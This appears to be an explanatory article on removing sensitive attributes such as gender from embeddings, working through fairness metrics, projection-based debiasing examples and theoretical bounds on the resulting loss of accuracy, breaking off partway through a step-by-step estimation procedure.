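# Removing sensitive-attribute bias from embeddings: the cost in retrieval and prediction accuracy, and how to judge it

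## Embeddings and what it means to remove an attribute from them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text, an image or a person's record. During training the model learns to place similar inputs close together, so a program can compare two photographs or two CVs by doing arithmetic on their vectors. Systems that take embeddings as input, such as search engines, image classifiers and tools for hiring or diagnosis, are called downstream models.

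Embeddings usually contain more information than the task needs. For example, the embedding of a chest X-ray or a CV may encode the person's sex. Such a property is a sensitive attribute if the embedding should not reveal it or if it should not affect results. Debiasing is any change meant to reduce the attribute's effect. The same numbers in an embedding often encode both the attribute and information the task needs, so removing the attribute can lower accuracy on the task.

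Which attributes count as sensitive depends on the application. In their survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) list gender, race, age and skin tone as the typical cases, but they also cover work that treats a photograph's place of origin or a video's background in the same way. They warn that the people pictured have seldom reported their own attributes, so most labels record an annotator's impression.

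In medicine the attribute can be a treatment. A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, shows up on an X-ray. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without drains, and five did better when the drain was there. A model that has learned to spot the drain finds patients whom a doctor has already treated and who therefore least need the diagnosis.

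### Three ways to use an embedding

Search relies on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A search system embeds the query, computes its cosine with every stored item and sorts the items by that value. The query and the items can be of different kinds. MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space, so a typed phrase can retrieve an X-ray.

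That common space also makes zero-shot classification possible, which means sorting images into classes without training on labelled examples of those classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image-and-text model CLIP, describes the method. Someone writes a short text for each class, the model embeds the texts and the image, and the program computes the cosine between the image and each text. It then scales the cosines and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Sourget and colleagues did this for each disease with two texts, "Chest" followed by the disease name and "Chest No Findings". As the CLIP paper notes, the embedded class texts serve as the weights of a linear classifier, so a stereotype in those embeddings becomes part of the classifier. In CLIP, "nurse" lies unusually close to "female" and "doctor"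 to "male", according to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

The third use, the more traditional one, is to train a small classifier on embeddings. *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) lists it with the other two as a purpose of MedSigLIP. The developer leaves the large model unchanged ("frozen"), stores the embeddings of some labelled cases and trains the classifier on them. The label to predict, such as a diagnosis or a profession, is the task label. Training often, but not always, gives better results than zero-shot classification. On diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye, Google reports a score of 0.857 for a trained linear classifier and 0.759 for zero-shot classification, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On cervical dysplasia, the zero-shot method scored higher, 0.889 to 0.864.

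A classifier learns how much weight to give each part of an embedding, so it can learn to ignore gender, and retraining it after debiasing can recover some of the lost accuracy. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so everything in the vector affects the ranking, and there is no way to compensate for removed information by retraining.

### Measuring performance and group differences

Utility is performance on the intended task. The first four metrics below measure it in different settings, and the last two compare groups of people.

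| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that are right | 90 right out of 100: 0.90 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | Positives score 0.9 and 0.4, negatives 0.6 and 0.1; three of the four pairs are in the right order: 0.75 |
| Recall@K | Share of queries whose correct item is among the first K results | The correct item is in the top 5 for 7 of 10 queries: Recall@5 = 0.70 |
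| nDCG | Sum of 1/log₂(rank + 1) over the relevant items, divided by the sum for the best possible order | The only relevant item is second: 0.63 / 1 = 0.63 |
| Demographic parity gap | Difference between groups in how often they receive a given prediction | 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women selected: 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity gap | Difference between groups in the share of true positive cases found | 45 of 50 ill men and 40 of 50 ill women found: 0.10 |

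The nDCG formula in the table is for items that are either relevant or not; graded versions give more relevant items a larger numerator. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a benchmarking guide, scores retrieval by nDCG over the first ten results. Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. If 90 of 100 patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy has an accuracy of 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.5, and it finds none of the patients who are ill.

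A model with no equal opportunity gap can still have a demographic parity gap. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are qualified for a job. A perfect model selects those 80 people, so its equal opportunity gap is zero and its demographic parity gap is 0.40. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) makes this point in favour of equalized odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity that requires equal rates of false alarms as well as equal rates of correct detection. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it satisfies demographic parity only if the groups have the same rate of positive cases.

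### Two things called bias

Dehdashtian and colleagues call "bias" an overloaded term, and in work on embeddings it has two easily confused senses. The first is encoded information, which means that someone can work out the attribute from the embedding. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the embedding. The second is unequal results, which means that the downstream model selects, finds or misdiagnoses one group more often than another. The gaps in the table measure this second kind of bias.

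Embeddings can encode a sensitive attribute even when performance is fairly similar across groups. Sourget and colleagues used a linear probe to predict patients' sex from the embeddings of one model, MedImageInsight, with an AUROC of 0.98. Yet across their six models, diagnostic performance differed mainly between age groups, and less between women and men. They caution that a successful probe does not show that a model uses the attribute for anything else. A disease classifier may give no weight to the part of the vector that differs by sex.

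The 200 job applicants can also illustrate the reverse. This time the embedding is a single digit, which is 1 for 40 of the men and 40 of the women, and 0 for everyone else. An employer who knows the digit learns nothing about an applicant's gender. If the 40 men with a 1 are all qualified, and the 40 women with a 1 include all 20 who are qualified, an employer who selects the 1s finds every qualified woman but misses 20 of the 60 qualified men. The employer also selects 20 unqualified women. The demographic parity gap is zero because equal numbers are selected from each group, but the equal opportunity gap is 0.33.

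Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found the same pattern in real records. They took a Dutch dataset, removed half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them, and trained a model to produce representations that looked alike in both groups. The AUROC of the best probe fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing, and the AUROC on the task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The model became fairer by demographic parity, where the gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but less fair by equalized odds, where the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

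Such an embedding can still reveal the attribute among people with the same task label, even when it no longer does so across the whole population. This is called conditional leakage. When Parikh and colleagues ran the probe only among people with the same task label, it still reached 0.79. The toy example has the same flaw, since a qualified applicant with a 0 is certainly a man.

Encoded information can still be harmful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many chest X-ray models and found that those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have more unequal errors across groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that predict a healthy X-ray and 0.59 for sex in models that predict a collapsed lung. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation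 models in medical imaging*, found that a linear probe could predict sex from the embeddings of one model, CheXzero, with an AUROC of 0.92, and could identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. CheXzero also wrongly declared female and Black patients healthy more often than other patients.

That last result seems to conflict with the small differences by sex in the study by Sourget and colleagues, who also tested CheXzero. The different measures may partly explain this. Sourget and colleagues compared scores such as AUROC within each group, which depend only on whether ill patients in that group rank above healthy ones. The CheXzero study counted errors at a fixed cut-off. If every woman's disease score were slightly too low, the ranking among women would be unchanged, but the model would miss more ill women at that cut-off. So calling an embedding "unbiased" means little unless the author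 specifies the sense of the word and the measure used.

### A removal worked by hand

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for a computer science PhD student in a university directory where two students' pages are identical except for the names, John and Mary. If the embedding places computing words nearer to male names, the search engine will rank John's page above Mary's. A small version of this example uses vectors of three numbers, which stand, in order, for computer science, gender (positive for male, negative for female) and electronics.

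The query "computer science PhD student" is (4, 1, 0). The 1 is a slight male lean that the model has picked up from its training text. Mary's page is (4, −3, 0) and John's is (4, 3, 0). The third page belongs to Peter, an electronics technician who does some programming: (2, 1, 2). For Mary the cosine is

(4×4 + 1×(−3) + 0×0) / (√17 × 5) = 13 / 20.6 = 0.63.

John scores 0.92 and Peter 0.73. Mary fits the query exactly but ranks last, below a man with a different occupation.

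To remove gender, take the vector g of length 1 that points along it, here (0, 1, 0), and subtract from each vector v its share in that direction:

v′ = v − (v · g) g

For Mary, v · g is −3, so her vector becomes (4, 0, 0). John's vector and the query also become (4, 0, 0), and Peter's becomes (2, 0, 2). Mary and John now both have a cosine of 1.00 with the query, and Peter drops to third place with 0.71. With Mary and John as the relevant results, nDCG rises from 0.92 to 1.00, so the removal makes the results of this search both fairer and more accurate.

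Now let someone look for members of a women's computing society with the query (4, −3, 0).

| Page | First query, before | First query, after | Second query, before | Second query, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| John | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Peter | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Before the removal, Mary ranked clearly first. Afterwards she ties with John, and the search engine has to choose between them at random, so Recall@1 for this query falls from 1 to an average of 0.5. The operation was identical, but this time the person searching had a legitimate use for gender. Lian and colleagues raise the same problem for image generators, where a prompt may explicitly ask for a picture of a man or a woman.

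Removing gender is easier in this example than in a real embedding, which has no coordinate reserved for it. Someone has to estimate the gender direction from data, and if the men and women in that data also differ in occupation or age, removing the direction also removes some information about those attributes.

### The word-embedding study of 2016

Most researchers trace this kind of removal to a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who credit an independent, simpler attempt by Schmidt in 2015. They used a version of word2vec that was trained on Google News and assigns 300 numbers to each word. It could solve analogies by subtraction, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

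They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among these differences. They then subtracted the component along that direction from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", as in the example above. Finally, they adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally close to both.

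*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) left gender in the embeddings of words that refer to it by definition, such as "queen" and "father". It identified 218 of these words from dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. No dictionary sorts photographs or CVs in this way, and later erasers (functions that remove information about an attribute from finished embeddings), such as the well-known *LEACE* (2023), commonly treat every vector alike.

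Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 top analogies that the embedding produced for "she" and "he". A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. The debiased embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard word tasks barely changed. They went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two tests of whether related words have similar vectors, and stayed at 57.0 on an analogy test.

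Those figures are good evidence that the removal left the general structure of the vocabulary intact, but weak evidence about what is lost in practical use. None of the three tests involved ranking documents or predicting anything about a person, and the search for a PhD student was a thought experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues did point out one loss, which is that making "grandfather" and "grandmother" interchangeable hides the fact that only "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation.

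## Deciding what should be removed and what the task needs

In the worked example, removing gender improved the search for a PhD student but spoiled the search for members of a women's society. A developer therefore has to decide what the embedding may still encode before choosing how to change it. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) propose a taxonomy for this decision in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*. Discriminative foundation models are general-purpose models, such as CLIP, that label or match images instead of generating them. The taxonomy classifies tasks by whether they concern people, whether people from different backgrounds would agree on the labels, and whether the purpose is to judge individuals or to show a range of people.

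### Three questions about the task

When a task does not concern people, such as telling cats from dogs or finding a picture of an oak tree, Ali and colleagues ask only that performance stay high. They set aside harder cases such as the query "beautiful building", which could favour Christian churches over the buildings of other religions.

For tasks about people, developers can count a model's errors only when people agree on the labels. Most people agree on whether someone in a photograph wears glasses, so a developer can count how many cases the model misses in each group. Nobody can do this for "genius", or for "criminal" versus "innocent person". For such labels, Ali and colleagues require demographic parity, meaning that the model applies the label to each group at the same rate. Equal rates do not make such a classifier legitimate. If a model called equal shares of women and men criminals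 based on their faces, its labels would still be guesses, so the right decision is not to build it.

The third question, about purpose, matters most in search. A university choosing pictures of scientists for a recruitment leaflet may prefer to show people of many backgrounds, even if its collection contains few women. Ali and colleagues mention the role model effect, in which people who never see a scientist like themselves may not consider becoming one. The last two questions together give four targets.

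| | Judging individuals | Showing a range of people |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that people agree on | Equal opportunity: the model finds the same share of true cases in each group | The same number of correct results from each group |
| Labels that people dispute | Demographic parity: the model selects the same share of each group | The same number of results from each group |

The distinction between the two rows is not always clear. Ali and colleagues require demographic parity for "doctor" versus "nurse" when a dataset does not record people's professions. But whether someone is a nurse is a fact, even if the label is missing. If most of the nurses in the photographs are women, a perfect classifier would fail the test. It is better to label a sample of the photographs than to require demographic parity because the labels are missing.

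Ali and colleagues also found that the best remedy depends on the target. They searched a collection of photographs for nine professions and compared the numbers of men and women among the correct results in the first ten. With the original CLIP, the difference averaged 80% of those results, equivalent to a split of nine to one. Fair PCA, which erases gender information from the embedding, lowered the difference to 49%. Paired queries lowered it to 22% without changing the embedding. This method searches separately for, for example, "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor", and takes half the results from each. In all three cases, at least 99% of the first ten results were correct. A developer who only wants a balanced page of search results may therefore not need to debias the embedding. However, paired queries do not produce a debiased embedding for other tasks, and they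 work only for attributes that can be stated in a query.

### Neutral and explicit queries

The query "a doctor" is neutral because it doesn't specify gender. The query "a female doctor" is explicit, so a system that ignores the word "female" gives a wrong answer.

Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, tested debiasing on gender-neutral and gender-explicit prompts in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that relies on CLIP's text embeddings. For neutral prompts such as "a photo of a designer", the original generator's fairness score corresponds to an average gender split of about 86 to 14. Projection, a version of the subtraction in the worked example, improved this only to about 83 to 17. For explicit prompts, the original generator always produced the specified gender. After projection, only 58% of the images for "female" prompts and 79% of those for "male" prompts showed the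 correct gender. Lian and colleagues found a similar drop with projection, from 75.4% to 53.4%. Their starting figure is lower because they checked only the five explicit prompts whose images matched the text worst.

Hirota and colleagues avoided this loss by training a small network on captions with the gendered words removed, so that "a person is eating salad" ends up equally close to "a woman is eating salad" and "a man is eating salad". Every image for a prompt that specified a gender then showed that gender, and the gender split for neutral prompts improved to about 78 to 22.

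*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for models that caption photographs. If a photograph does not make the person's gender clear, the caption should say "person". If it does, the caption should keep "man" or "woman". In both cases, the rest of the meaning should survive. The method measures the size of each embedding's component along the gender directions and removes that component only if its size is below a threshold, because photographs with a clearly visible gender tend to have larger values. The values for clear and ambiguous photographs overlap, so any threshold leaves some guesses about gender in place and erases some clearly visible genders. Ambiguous photographs with very strong stereotypes most need correcting, but their values can be above the threshold, in which case the method leaves their embeddings unchanged.

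### Legitimate information and stereotypes

One test of whether a task needs a sensitive attribute is to change the attribute, hold everything else fixed and see whether the correct answer changes. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood in men and below 12 in women. A reading of 12.5 therefore indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman, and a model without access to the patient's sex will get one of them wrong. By contrast, a woman in a hospital uniform is no more likely to be a nurse than a man with the same uniform and name badge.

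The test is harder to apply when the attribute only changes the odds that a document is relevant. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, give the example of sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups than in others, so a patient's background can be a good reason to retrieve different documents. They contrast this with dialect. When they rewrote health questions with features of African American Language, all six search systems they tested ranked the doctor's answer lower. The patient's need had not changed, so the results should not have changed. Dialect reveals something about the writer without stating it, so a filter that looks for words like "female" will miss it.

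Answering questions about groups also requires the attribute. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer (which groups are overrepresented in an occupation), from normative ones, which depend on values (whether an employer should try to recruit more of one group). In late 2024 they put 16,000 multiple-choice questions to ten language models, and half of the questions called for a distinction between groups. They then added instructions to avoid bias on three of the larger models, which nearly always made the models worse at drawing the distinctions. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither women nor men were. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes that such models lack the ability to draw these distinctions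 and suggests that they use an easy rule of thumb about fairness instead. Erasing gender from embeddings, however, removes the information itself, so a search for statistics on women in nursing has less information to match on.

Gender information also has a legitimate use in grammar. A German translation of "the nurse is there" has to begin with "der" or "die", so the translator needs a gender that the English doesn't specify. To remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender, *Dual Debiasing* (2025) estimates the stereotype from 219 professions that have no gender by definition, and the factual signal from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". Where the source text leaves gender open, it may be best to offer both versions. Wang and colleagues mention the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", for which a translation program can show both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

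The information to be removed and the information the task needs may be distinct in principle, but the same parts of a model can carry both. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) traced gender through models that embed text for search. They found that a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between words, carries both the gender signal and the signal that matches the query's terms to the document's.

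### Four verdicts on ten results

Suppose a company's photo library holds 100 pictures, 60 of women and 40 of men. Twenty of the pictures show chief executives, 8 women and 12 men. The first ten results of a search for "CEO" are all chief executives, 4 women and 6 men.

| Target | Women needed among the ten | Verdict on these results |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from gender, or results proportional to the collection | 6 | Two women too few |
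| Equal error rates | 4 | Pass |
| Equal numbers per group | 5 | One woman too few |
| Results proportional to American chief executives (28% women) | 3 | One woman too many |

Independence and proportionality to the collection share a row because they are the same requirement here. If the search returns the same percentage of the library's women as of its men, the results have the same gender mix as the library. The results pass the error-rate test because the search found half of the chief executives in each group (4 of 8 and 6 of 12) and returned only chief executives.

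The size of a gap also depends on the measure. The demographic parity gap is 6/40 − 4/60 = 0.08. In a library ten times as large, with the same mix and the same ten results, it would shrink to 0.008, although the user would see the same page. Ali and colleagues therefore compare each group's share of the results with its share of the pictures not retrieved. By that measure, the gap is 0.44 in the small library and 0.40 in the large one.

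Studies of image search often report MaxSkew@M, the largest value across groups of the logarithm of a group's share of the top M results divided by its target share. Papers can define the target differently, so MaxSkew@M can refer to different quantities. Lian and colleagues use the group's share of the collection, which gives log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for these ten results. Hirota and colleagues use equal shares, which gives log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18.

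Equal error rates suit decisions about individuals where reliable labels exist, such as diagnosis. Independence suits labels that nobody can verify, such as "a friendly person". Equal numbers from each group suit pictures meant to encourage or include people. Proportional results suit a user who wants an accurate impression of some population, but someone has to choose the population. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, recall that in 2015 only 10% of Google's top 100 images for "CEO" showed women, although women were 28% of chief executives in the United States. The American figure is a poor standard for a search in India, and any country's figure reflects whom companies have promoted. Oesterling and colleagues warn that a biased reference population biases the results.

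These targets conflict whenever the groups differ in how often the label applies to them, and Ali and colleagues conclude that no system can meet every target at once. Some targets also cannot be met with some collections. If the library had pictures of only three female chief executives, a page with five women would have to include two wrong results.

### Groups and labels

All of these targets require knowing who belongs to which group. Ali and colleagues used third-party labels that sort faces into two genders and seven racial groups. For another dataset, they took gender from captions, so a picture of a woman counts as neutral if every caption calls her "a doctor".

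Perceived gender is a reasonable label for a page of search results, where the concern is what viewers see, but a poor one for hiring or medicine. There the harm falls on the person being labeled, and the relevant fact may be how applicants describe themselves or what a patient's body is like. If the labels have only two categories, non-binary people either drop out of the data or end up in a group that a stranger picked for them, and a gap of zero between women and men does not show how the system treats non-binary people.

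A developer without labels can use a model to predict them. Ali and colleagues fitted fair PCA once with annotators' labels and once with CLIP's predictions. They then tested whether each of 13 queries, such as "boss" and "nurse", had the same average similarity to men's faces as to women's. A statistically significant difference remained for one query with the annotators' labels and for 11 with the predicted labels, though the differences were far smaller than before debiasing. Predicted labels may therefore be good enough for fitting a debiasing method. They are riskier for evaluating it because they can share the bias being tested, and Ali and colleagues used real labels for every evaluation. Hirota and colleagues, whose method needs no labels, still hired people to label the images it produced.

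Checking attributes one at a time can hide gaps in how combinations of them are represented. When Oesterling and colleagues searched for ten occupations, people labelled Indian made up 24% of the top 50 results, but Indian women made up only 2.8%. Two genders, seven racial groups and nine age bands make 126 groups, too many to all appear in 50 results, so the developer has to choose which combinations matter.

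### Writing the decision down

The developer should record these choices before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever target the model meets. The developer should also commit in the record to reporting a figure for each query, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. Ali and colleagues point out that a search for "home-maker" that returns mostly women and one for "technician" that returns mostly men look balanced together. The two specifications below are for the photo library and the chest X-rays with drains.

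| | Photo search for a careers brochure | Detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank photographs for a typed job title | Flag patients who may have a collapsed lung |
| Target | Equal numbers of women and men among the first ten results of each neutral query | Equal opportunity: the same share of collapsed lungs detected in each group |
| Groups | Women and men as annotators perceive them, with "unclear" as a separate label | Sex and age band from hospital records, alone and in combination |
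| Population | The company's photo library, with a count of women and men for each job title | Patients at the hospital who do not yet have a drain |
| Remove | Gender from neutral queries | Signs of a chest drain |
| Keep | Gender in explicit queries; the job title | Signs of the disease; sex and age where they change the diagnosis |

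## Why removal costs accuracy and how to estimate the loss beforehand

Once a developer has written down the target, they can estimate the resulting loss of accuracy before changing any embedding. The loss depends mainly on β, the association between the task label and the attribute. β is the rate of positive task labels in one attribute group minus the rate in the other. Among the 200 job applicants in the first section, 60% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified, so β is 0.40. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of the images with a drain and 11% of those without one show a collapsed lung, so β is about 0.77.

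When β is zero, the attribute alone doesn't help predict the label. When β is 1 or −1, the attribute determines the label, so removing the attribute from the embedding also removes the label. Most real tasks fall between these cases.

### The fewest errors that equal selection rates allow

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier's predictions are independent of the attribute, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least |β|.

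1. Suppose that a share π of a group is truly positive and the classifier selects a share r. Each wrong prediction changes the number selected by one, so the classifier must be wrong about at least |π − r| of the group.
2. Independence means that r is the same in both groups. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |π₁ − r| + |r − π₀|.
3. The route from π₁ to π₀ by way of r cannot be shorter than the direct route, so the sum is at least |π₁ − π₀|, which is |β|.

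The single-digit embedding in the first section reaches this minimum, with an error rate of 0.20 in each group. Selecting 20 people from each group would give the same sum of error rates, but all the errors would be qualified men turned down. If 60 were selected from each group, the sum would again be the same, but all the errors would be unqualified women selected. All three splits satisfy the bound, but at least one group must have an error rate of |β|/2 or more.

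Overall accuracy can stay high even when removal damages predictions for a small group. Suppose there are 900 male and 100 female applicants, and 60% of each group is qualified. A classifier that selects 60% of each group could be right about every man and wrong about 40 women, and its overall accuracy would still be 96%.

If a developer tolerates some inequality, the minimum falls to |β| minus the permitted demographic parity gap. For the applicants, a gap of 0.10 lowers the minimum from 0.40 to 0.30.

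These minimums apply to total errors, not to the errors that debiasing adds. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict which adults in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Here β is 0.197, but the error rates already added up to 0.275 before debiasing, so the theorem alone did not imply a loss. They then trained the network against an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the first one's internal representation.

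| Weight on defeating the adversary | Demographic parity gap | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Most of the gap closed with little loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then narrowed the gap by only 0.004 and added 0.065 to the sum of the error rates. At a weight of 50, that sum was 0.360, more than twice the theoretical minimum of 0.169, so much of the final loss came from the method and the difficulty of the task.

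The bound applies to demographic parity but not to targets that a perfect classifier can meet, such as equal error rates (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*). It also does not strictly apply after linear erasure. Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. This makes the groups' average scores equal, but the share of each group above a cut-off can still differ.

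### How much information can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit that does not depend on the task. Let X be the original embedding, A the attribute and Z the erased embedding. If Z contains no information about A, it retains at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

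The derivation uses I(Z;X), the number of bits that Z and X share. The eraser computes Z from X alone, so learning A as well as X adds nothing about Z:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

Perfect erasure makes I(Z;A) zero. The last term cannot exceed H(X|A), which gives the limit.

With eight equally common embeddings, four of women (W1 to W4) and four of men (M1 to M4), identifying one takes three bits. Knowing the gender reduces this to two bits, so H(X|A) is 2. An eraser can reach this limit by pairing each woman with a different man and mapping each pair to its own output.

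Losing one bit of three can matter a lot, because a yes-or-no task label contains at most one bit. Suppose W1, M1, M2 and M3 are qualified, so β is 0.50. Any single prediction for a pair with one qualified and one unqualified member is wrong about one of them.

| Pairing | Mixed pairs | Sum of the two error rates | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1–M1, W2–M2, W3–M3, W4–M4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| W1–M4, W2–M1, W3–M2, W4–M3 | 4 | 1.00 | 2 |

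The first pairing reaches Zhao and Gordon's minimum. The second preserves just as much information, but the employer's predictions are no more accurate than a coin toss. An eraser that ignores the task label has no criterion that favors the first pairing.

With partial erasure, an embedding that keeps u bits must reveal at least u − H(X|A) bits about the attribute, so keeping 2.5 bits in this example would reveal at least half a bit about gender.

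Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many embeddings and that no embedding occurs in more than one group. They defend the first assumption with the example of word embeddings, since a language has a finite number of words. They also warn that on some datasets no eraser can reach the limit. These quantities are hard to estimate from samples, so the result is more useful for understanding the loss of accuracy than for estimating it beforehand.

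### Why a useful embedding still reveals the attribute

He et al. prove that, for linear classifiers, no embedding can predict the task label well while completely hiding the attribute both overall and among people with the same label whenever β is not zero.

Linear guardedness holds exactly when the average embedding is the same in both groups, so every linear score must also have the same average in both. Now suppose that a score reveals nothing about gender beyond what the task label reveals. Qualified people then average g₁ and unqualified people g₀, whatever their gender. In a group where a share π is qualified, the average score is g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀). The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore

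β(g₁ − g₀).

Guardedness requires this to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score is useless for telling qualified people from unqualified ones. A useful score can satisfy guardedness only if it differs between men and women with the same label.

The numbers below are for a case in which 75% of the men and 25% of the women are qualified.

| | Average score, qualified | Average score, unqualified | Average score, whole group |
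|---|---|---|---|
| Men before erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Women before erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Men after erasure | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Women after erasure | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Shifting every man's score down by half a point makes the group averages equal, but among qualified applicants, a low score now suggests that the applicant is a man. Squeezing the men's scores together, for example to averages of 0.33 for qualified men and 0 for unqualified men, would also satisfy guardedness, but qualified men and women would still score differently on average.

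The literature on fair classification has long described this conflict as one between independence, in which a prediction reveals nothing about the attribute, and separation, in which it reveals nothing more once the true label is known. Work by He and colleagues shows that a stronger eraser does not remove the conflict. If the erased embedding is completely independent of the attribute, so that even a nonlinear classifier cannot recover it, then by the same argument no useful score can satisfy separation. SPLINCE, an eraser designed to preserve the linear task signal, has the same conflict, because it comes from the target and not from the method. The conditional leakage that Parikh and colleagues measured is an example of what remains after erasure.

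The developer must therefore decide which kind of information to remove. He et al. propose an eraser that works within each task label and leaves the overall association in place. This suits a hospital that shares embeddings for a diagnosis and accepts that the diagnosis carries some information about treatment, but not a developer who wants equal selection rates.

### Estimating the loss for a linear classifier

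The shift in the table also lets us predict the loss in AUROC, which compares positive cases with negative ones. Before erasure, qualified men scored one point higher than unqualified women on average. Afterwards the difference is half a point, while qualified women score a point and a half higher than unqualified men. Erasure does not change comparisons within a gender.

Let Δ be the distance between the average scores of positive and negative cases in the same group, in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUROC within a group is Φ(Δ/√2). For pairs from different groups, the formulas of He and colleagues give

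Φ((1−β)Δ/√2) for pairs that follow the association, and

Φ((1+β)Δ/√2) for pairs that go against it.

When β is positive, a pair follows the association if its positive case comes from the group with more positives. A sample of 100 men and 100 women with the rates above has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people, which gives 10,000 pairs. If the AUROC within each gender is 0.90, Δ/√2 is 1.28.

| Pair | Number of pairs | AUROC after erasure |
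|---|---|---|
| Two people of the same gender | 3,750 | 0.90 |
| Qualified man, unqualified woman | 5,625 | Φ(0.64) = 0.74 |
| Qualified woman, unqualified man | 625 | Φ(1.92) = 0.97 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 0.81 |

If the classifier scored 0.90 on every type of pair before erasure, its overall score falls by 0.09. The gain on the last type of cross-group pair hardly helps because those pairs are so rare.

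Repeating the calculation for other values of β shows how quickly the loss grows when the groups are equal in size and half of all people are qualified.

| β | Predicted overall AUROC | Loss from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.880 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 | 0.814 | 0.086 |
| 0.75 | 0.691 | 0.209 |

The loss is roughly proportional to the square of β, because a larger β increases both the shift and the share of pairs that the shift harms.

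In practice the two groups seldom have the same Δ, and the original classifier has usually exploited the attribute, so its AUROC differs between types of pair from the start. To make the estimate for a real embedding, a developer needs a sample with both labels and can proceed as follows:

1. Count the four combinations of task label and attribute. This gives π₁ and π₀, the rates of positive labels in the two groups, and the share of each type of pair.
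2. Train a linear classifier for the task on the original embeddings and measure its AUROC on new cases, separately for each type of pair.
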